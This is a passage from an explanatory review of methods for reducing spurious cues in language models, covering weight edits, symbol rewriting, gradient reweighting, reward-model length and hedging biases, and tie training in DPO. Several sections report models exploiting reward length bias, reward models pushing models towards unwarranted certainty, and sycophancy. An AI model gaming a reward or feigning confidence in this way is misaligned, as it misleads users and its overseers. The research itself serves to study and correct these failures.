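They then found 134 attention heads in those layers that, when processing the irrelevant detail, worked against its use in the solution. Doubling these heads' output fixed 51% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 19% for random heads from other layers. This experiment used only problems the model had got wrong, so it doesn't show how many right answers the change would make wrong.

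### SWEET

In November 2026, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, introduced a method that edits a model's weights to reduce the influence of irrelevant details. It requires no training and works in four steps:

1. **Collect pairs.** Find 20 problems that the model solves in their original form but gets wrong when they contain an irrelevant detail.
2. **Find two directions.** At each layer, the sequence-level direction is the average difference between the model's internal states (its activations) while it writes its response to the altered problem and while it writes its response to the original. For the token-level direction, the model reads the same written solution after each version of the problem, and the method compares its states only where its predictions of the next word differ most. Each direction is then a vector d of length one.
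3. **Find the components that write along them.** Every attention head and neuron adds its own vector c to the state. A positive value of dᵀc means that the component pushes the state towards the one typical of altered problems.
4. **Remove that part of their output.** For each selected component with output weights W, the new weights are W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron has output weights W = (2, 1). The part of W along d has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2d = (1.2, 1.6) leaves W′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of W′ and d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the neuron can no longer change the state along d, but the rest of its output stays the same.

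SWEET applies the token-level direction to the highest-scoring quarter of the neurons with positive scores, and the sequence-level direction to all attention heads with positive scores. It makes this edit once, whereas the steering method for clinical notes has to correct each answer separately.

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, before and after the edit.

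| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6% → 52.8% | 34.5% → 51.9% | 29.0% → 1.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.1% → 68.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 14.0% → 3.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% → 63.3% | 46.1% → 61.5% | 23.1% → 2.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.4% → 78.1% | 66.4% → 75.7% | 11.9% → 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7% → 74.0% | 65.6% → 73.0% | 14.5% → 1.3% |
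| Average | 65.2% → 67.2% | 53.7% → 65.5% | 17.6% → 2.5% |

Accuracy on altered problems rose by an average of 11.8 points. Earlier methods that steer or edit models along similar directions reached about 60% at best.

Good evidence links the token-level direction to taking in an extra condition. The words most closely associated with it include "also" and "additionally". Editing along it reduced the share of responses that repeated wording from the irrelevant detail by 77.5%, compared with only 0.6% for the sequence-level direction. The sequence-level direction is harder to interpret, but editing along it shortened responses even to the original problems.

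### How much of the gain is shorter reasoning?

A much simpler method achieved about three quarters of SWEET's gain on the altered problems. Forcing the models to stop reasoning and answer after 4,096 tokens, instead of the 16,384 allowed in the main tests, raised accuracy on these problems from 53.7% to 62.4%. Accuracy on the originals was almost unchanged, at 65.3%. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from reasoning for too long, perhaps because the models keep returning to the irrelevant detail, rather than from a simple mistake like subtracting the small kiwis.

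The same comparison shows that a smaller relative gap can come with lower accuracy. A prompt that limits each reasoning step to about five words had the smallest gap, 2.4%. But it lowered accuracy on the original problems from 65.2% to 52.2%, and accuracy on the altered problems fell too.

SWEET's own results include a similar case. On AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 54.4% to 40.0%, a loss of 13 problems out of 90. Its accuracy on the altered problems also fell slightly, from 43.3% to 41.1%, so the gap closed only because the model got worse at the originals. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also lost 2.2 percentage points on the original GSM-Symbolic problems.

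Some of these losses might be avoidable. Fu and colleagues chose one setting for all five models, using 100 problems from the Math500 benchmark and their altered versions. When they edited only attention heads, Qwen3-4B did better on these problems with 5% of its positive-scoring heads edited (94% on originals and 88% on altered problems) than with all of them edited (93% and 79%).

Fu and colleagues left the 100 problems out of the final tests, but the test problems are still very similar to them. All are mathematics questions, and the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote all the irrelevant details. They acknowledge that they tested no other kind of alteration or task. GSM-P1 would be a natural next test, since a model that gives less weight to conditions introduced by "also" might miss one that matters. Accuracy on the original problems only partly checks for this.

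Another limit is that four of the five models learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that models trained this way were about as prone to spurious correlations as ordinary language models. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning were less prone to them, so SWEET may have less to fix in those models.

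### Replacing familiar names with symbols

Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers in a problem, but the evidence for this is weaker. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. For several of these eight, the larger numbers in the changed problems explained some or all of the fall in accuracy.

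Familiar names can do more harm in logic problems. Suppose the rules are that all cats are reptiles and all reptiles are cold-blooded. It follows that cats are cold-blooded, but a model may answer that they are warm-blooded because real cats are. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, measured this on PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems. GPT-4o scored 85.0% on problems that fit common sense, 67.0% on problems with terms swapped to contradict common sense, and 78.3% on problems with random strings in place of the terms.

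Their remedy, causality-aware post-training (CAPT), removes the names before the model sees the problem:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three examples that a person has corrected, finds the events or terms in the problem and replaces them with symbols.
2. A program assigns a random capital letter to each symbol, so no letter can become a cue itself.
3. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tunes on the rewritten problems, usually with written reasoning.
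4. New problems go through the same rewriting before the small model answers them.

In one problem from CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, an alarm rings with a probability of 51% if the husband sets it and 42% if he doesn't. The question is whether setting it makes ringing more likely. After the rewriting, the husband's action might become A and the ringing C. The model then only has to compare the probability of C when A is 1 and when A is 0. It is 9 percentage points higher when A is 1, so the answer is yes.

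The table gives results for training with written reasoning. Both methods used only training problems that fit common sense, so the other two test sets are out of distribution.

| Training | PrOntoQA: fits common sense / contradicts it / random strings | CLadder: fits common sense / contradicts it / random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 examples | 99.5 / 70.8 / 79.0% | 68.0 / 68.9 / 62.7% |
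| CAPT, 100 examples | 87.5 / 82.5 / 81.0% | 76.0 / 78.0 / 69.4% |
| Standard, 90% of the data | 100 / 74.0 / 83.8% | 95.4 / 95.7 / 88.1% |
| CAPT, 90% of the data | 99.5 / 93.0 / 96.8% | 93.1 / 94.6 / 88.6% |

CAPT clearly works on PrOntoQA problems that contradict common sense, where it reached 93.0% while more data barely helped standard training. With only 100 training examples, however, CAPT lowered in-distribution performance on PrOntoQA by 12 points, although Gui and Ji write that such losses stay within 3%.

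On CLadder, familiar names were not the main obstacle, since standard training did as well on problems that contradict common sense as on those that fit it. CAPT still outperformed standard training by 8 to 9 points on both sets when trained on 100 examples, but this advantage disappeared with most of the data. The gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini, which had already solved part of each problem by defining the variables.

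CAPT assumes that a problem's text X comes from two separate sources, its event names and its logical structure S, and that only S determines the answer Y. With the names randomised, the prediction becomes

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(Y | s) P(s | X).

The method also needs a language model that can identify the events reliably, and Gui and Ji tested it only on yes-or-no questions. They warn that it may remove useful context. In the kiwi problem, for example, if "smaller than average" and "given to his sister" both became the letter B, the model could not determine whether to subtract the five kiwis.

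## Planted tokens and answer length in post-training data

Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. The training data consist of good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one labeled, so spurious cues can appear in the answers as well as the questions. If the better answers tend to contain a particular token, run longer or sound more certain, the model may learn to produce those features whether or not they improve an answer.

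### Planted cues under three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses pairs, with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same request x. It minimises −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

m = β [log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))].

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the fixed model it started from, and β is a constant. The margin m grows as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individual answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. It makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely than they were under the starting model.

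In 2025, researchers compared the three methods by planting cues in 10% or 90% of the training data for mathematics, instructions with constraints, and questions about a document. Some cues were surface features that correlated with the right answer, while others came from training data that covered too narrow a range of inputs. Accuracy often, but not always, fell as the share of planted data rose. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with a complex context. The position of the cue probably matters too, because a feature that both answers share tends to cancel out of m, while a feature found only in the preferred answers raises m directly.

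*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers that differ in their reliance on a spurious cue. GPT-4o wrote sound reasoning for each question, then rewrote it to follow a shortcut such as a stereotype, word overlap or verbosity. The loss adds a penalty that lasts until the model favors the sound version by a set margin, whereas DPO's training signal weakens once the model ranks the two correctly. LLaMA-2-13B scored 95.9% on HANS after this training, compared with 57.9% after DPO.

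However, the training pairs also came partly from HANS, and BERT had already reached near-perfect scores after training on HANS-like items. Results on data outside the training sources were mixed. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, the method scored 67.2% against DPO's 41.8%, but on WinoBias, a test of gender bias, every method scored about 50%. DPO's failures are also hard to interpret. A DeepSeek model trained with DPO scored 51.2% on HANS but only 37.9% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so it had apparently lost the ability to do the task.

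### SART and its clean validation set

Shortcut-aware reasoning training (SART) tries to find the individual examples that teach a cue. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, start from each example's gradient g, which determines how the example would change the model's weights. They compare it with g_V, the average gradient on a validation set in which the cue doesn't determine the answer. Two quantities go into the score:

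- **Alignment:** A = (g · g_V) / (‖g‖ ‖g_V‖), which is 1 if the example and the validation set push the weights in the same direction and −1 if they push in opposite directions.
- **Concentration:** R, the share of the total gradient size that comes from the tokens of the final answer and not from the reasoning before it.

The score is

S = a · max(0, τ_A − A) + b · max(0, R − τ_R),

and the example gets a weight of e^(−λS) in training. Cao and colleagues set a and b to 1, τ_A to 0.3, τ_R to 0.5 and λ to 3. An example with an alignment of −0.1 and a concentration of 0.8 has a score of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so its weight is e^(−2.1), or about 0.12. SART also changes the gradients themselves. It halves the part from the answer tokens when R is above 0.5, and it projects out the part along g_V when A is below 0.3.

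The tests used a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, less than a thirtieth the size of the original BERT, and three artificial tasks. In the simplest, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the cue was whether the first number was at least 5. Each task had 2,000 training items, with answers set by the cue rule for 70% and by the true rule for 30%. The 500 validation and 1,000 test items all followed the true rule. The table gives accuracy on the half of the test items where the cue points to the wrong answer.

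| Method | Sums | Financial rules | Cause and effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.2% | 28.6% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Group DRO | 48.0% | 31.2% | 28.8% | 36.0% |
| Removing examples with a harmful estimated influence | 50.4% | 23.6% | 69.2% | 47.7% |
| Removing examples the model is very sure of | 26.6% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| SART | 95.8% | 78.8% | 89.0% | 87.9% |

Reweighting alone averaged 40.1% and changing the gradients alone averaged 40.5%, so most of the gain appeared only when SART did both. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the combination of settings used for the main results scored 87.9% in the table but 74.2% in a search over 80 combinations. Cao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

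This test of spurious cues is unusual because the cue rule produces wrong training labels, whereas in the 1,000-pair example every label is correct and the cue predicts most of them. For example, 3 and 9 add up to 12, but the cue rule gives the label "no" because 3 is less than 5. On sums where the cue rule and correct addition give different answers, about 70% of the training labels are wrong. A model that follows the cue therefore fits the training data better than one that adds correctly, so standard training's 3.2% is expected.

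SART can do better because it has another source for the true rule, the 500 validation items. That is a lot of clean data compared with the roughly 600 training items that follow the true rule. Cao and colleagues don't report how well a model does if it simply trains on the clean items, so it is hard to say how much the gradient score contributes. To collect such a set, a developer would also need to know a good deal about the cue, perhaps from an automatic search like UNMASK.

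### A projection that can remove the useful part

The projection step has a more basic problem. For every example with an alignment below 0.3, SART replaces the gradient with

g′ = g − γ (g · g_V / ‖g_V‖²) g_V,

where γ is 1 in the main experiment. Suppose g_V is (1, 0). An example with the gradient (−0.2, 0.98) works against the validation set, and the projection leaves (0, 0.98), which removes the harm. An example with the gradient (0.2, 0.98) would help on the validation set, but its alignment of 0.2 is also below 0.3. The projection again leaves (0, 0.98), and this time it has removed the useful part.

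This probably happened often. Cao and colleagues report that the alignments of examples without the shortcut clustered symmetrically around zero, so about half of them must have been slightly positive and most must have fallen below the threshold. Projecting only when the alignment is negative would avoid the problem.

The formula also makes SART's success puzzling. A step orthogonal to g_V leaves the validation loss unchanged to first order, so the model should learn little about the true rule from the projected examples. Other parts of the procedure may compensate, such as recomputing g_V only every five steps or treating the answer tokens separately. Running SART with the threshold at zero would help explain why it works.

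### Looking for the cue in the weight change

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, also project gradients, but their method, GRASP, needs no clean validation set and no description of the cue:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest single direction of that change, which two vectors u and v of length one describe.
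3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time removing the part of each gradient g that lies along this direction: g′ = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

Researchers tested GRASP on a known side effect of fine-tuning, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples all read like the work of a malicious programmer, and the model picks up this manner along with the task. GRASP removed all the harmful answers from a 32-billion-parameter coding model while keeping 98% of its performance on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut harmful answers to about a fifth.

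The method assumes that the cue pushes the weights in one consistent direction, and more strongly than the task does. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, assume nearly the opposite. They keep the strongest directions of the weight change and delete the weak ones, where they expect the cue to lie. Without further training, this narrowed the accuracy gap between groups where the cue works and groups where it fails. The gap shrank by 23% to 68% across three models and four datasets, including CivilComments and MultiNLI, while accuracy fell by less than two points.

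Sun and Troitskii's method failed on a planted token. They put a marker at the start of every negative film review but no positive ones. Fine-tuning on these reviews cut a small Qwen model's accuracy on a balanced test from about 87% to about 51%. Deleting weak directions only moved the model back towards its starting point, so the best remedy was to undo the fine-tuning.

These results are compatible if a cue's strength determines which directions encode it. The malicious manner and the film-review marker fit the training data perfectly, while identity terms predict toxicity only loosely. But a developer who hasn't identified the cue won't know its strength, so they can't tell which directions to delete.

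### Length and style in reward models

A reward model scores answers to requests. Developers train it on people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train a language model towards high-scoring answers. If people often preferred the longer answer, perhaps because it contained more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The language model then learns that longer answers score higher, even when they are no more helpful or accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as the most common way for language models to exploit a reward.

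In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer, which averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

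None of the five reward models passed the test. An older one based on DeBERTa chose between the concise answers no better than chance but strongly favoured the verbose correct answers, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. But an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions and may have added mistakes, which could explain some of the penalty on verbose answers.

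The five reward models were also biased against hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", and all five scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Training a language model on these scores would teach it to sound certain.

Their correction resembles SWEET's, but it removes a direction from the reward model's internal state instead of changing the weights. The direction is the average difference between the states for verbose and concise answers. Removing it closed much of the length gap without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. After the correction for hedging, a reward model still scored a direct answer above a hedged one where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but it now scored the hedged one higher where it ranked them wrongly. The approach did not work well for sycophancy or for the writing styles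 of particular language models, which don't seem to lie along a single direction.

### A penalty on length that costs accuracy

Developers can also correct the score directly, by subtracting a penalty for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used

corrected reward = original reward − λn/100,

where n is the number of tokens and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 4, an answer of 200 tokens loses 8 points and one of 150 tokens loses 6, so the longer answer must earn 2 more points from the reward model to come out level.

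They trained Llama 3.2 3B with this reward, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as in EIT and one of the newer reward models from the earlier tests. They ran the training four times at each of three penalties, then tested the trained models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, where the model also had to state its confidence.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
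| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The length penalty made answers 17% shorter at its highest setting, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because correcting one cue pushes the model towards another. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that the reward model already gives higher scores to answers without hedging.

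The fall in accuracy is a more serious problem than the rise in confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and confidence contributed only 4 of those 19 points. It isn't obvious why expressing more confidence would make a model less accurate, and the penalty may have damaged its open-ended answers more directly. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the model refused more questions. The accuracy estimate at the highest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% range of 29% to 52%. There is good evidence of a harmful side effect, but weaker evidence that confidence caused it.

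Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but length and sycophancy may still be connected. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophancy in some settings.

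### Corrections that pass the usual checks

The usual checks would not have revealed the damage, because researchers mostly test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning then produces different answers, on which the correction may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same corrected reward can help one starting model and harm another.

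One published method estimates how reward changes with answer length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. Within single prompts, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The correlation within prompts matters because training compares a language model's answers to the same prompt with each other. Using the corrected scores to choose the best of several answers lowered the quality of the chosen answers for two of the five reward models and raised it for two.

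The correction Fein and colleagues had proposed did better. It brought the correlations within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four. Some researchers worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct reward biases. In five, the true quality of the answers fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers after optimisation but did not check a stated list of other cues, and the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the optimised answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy.

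### Training on ties

A length penalty keeps rewarding shorter answers however short they already are. Training on ties can instead teach the model not to favor either shorter or longer answers. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a cue, such as length, and one is randomly labeled as preferred. Over many ties, the cue doesn't predict which answer is preferred.

DPO needs no changes to use ties. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

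−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss is smallest, at 0.693, when the margin m is 0. If the model favours one answer by a margin of 2, the loss is 1.127, so training pushes the model back towards favouring neither.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why ordinary preference pairs don't have this effect, however many a developer collects. They analyse a simplified model that gives each feature of an answer a weight. For small margins, the change in the weights, θ, settles where

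Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ contains the average difference in each feature between preferred and rejected answers, and Σ contains the average products of those differences. A cue gets a weight if preferred answers have more of it, or if it tends to occur with features that matter. More data from the same source gives more precise estimates of μ and Σ but doesn't change their true values. Ties increase the cue's entries in Σ without increasing its entry in μ, so the cue's weight shrinks. In the simplest case, if a quarter of the training pairs are ties and the cue varies five times as much in them as in ordinary pairs, the weight falls to at most 37.5% of its original value.

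*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a test in which Llama 3.2 1B had to choose between two made-up hotels for a user. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and other details correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Cues work as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
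| Cues no longer predict quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Cues point the wrong way | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Adding ties did not lower the model's score on the original distribution and raised it by 22.5 points when the cues were reversed. The model then did better with reversed cues than with uninformative ones, which is a little odd. Either the test sets differ in difficulty or the ties made the model slightly prefer answers that went against the cues.

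### Choosing the ties

In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are worth training on. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs.
2. Make candidate ties by taking preferred answers and changing only the cue, for example by deleting all emojis.
3. Compute the trained model's margin m on every tie, and keep those with the largest |m|.
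4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties.

A tie pushes the model in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the tie's margin. A tie with a margin of 0 therefore has no effect, and one with a margin of 2 pushes about three times as hard as one with a margin of 0.5. A large margin also suggests that the tie varies the cues the model relies on most. Computing the margin only requires running the model on the two answers. A more elaborate selection method, which estimated how each tie would change the model's weights, did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis.

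In the emoji task, the preferred answer was always the safer of the two. It usually contained more emojis in the training data but fewer in the test data. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B with the cues reversed.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection grows toward the whole pool, because the two methods use more of the same ties. Selection therefore saves training time but doesn't remove more of the cue than a large pool of ties would.

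Making the ties is the harder part. Deleting emojis leaves an answer's content intact, but shortening an answer usually removes information, so the two versions are no longer equally good. Randomly labeling such pairs would teach the model that the lost information doesn't matter. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to construct reliable ties, and they tested the method only with cues they had planted or controlled.

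Ties may not prevent bias substitution either. The equation for θ predicts substitution when two cues are correlated and the ties cover only one. Suppose that length and confident wording each differ by 0.3 on average between preferred and rejected answers, and that these differences have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.5. Leaving out the common factor 2/β, each cue gets a weight of 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. If ties hold the weight on length at zero, the weight on confident wording rises to 0.3, a 50% increase.

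The hotel experiments could not have detected such a shift, because each tie varied all the spurious details at once and left no other known cue for the model to rely on. One could test for the shift by training on ties that vary only in length, then measuring confidence, sycophancy and TriviaQA accuracy as in the penalty experiment.
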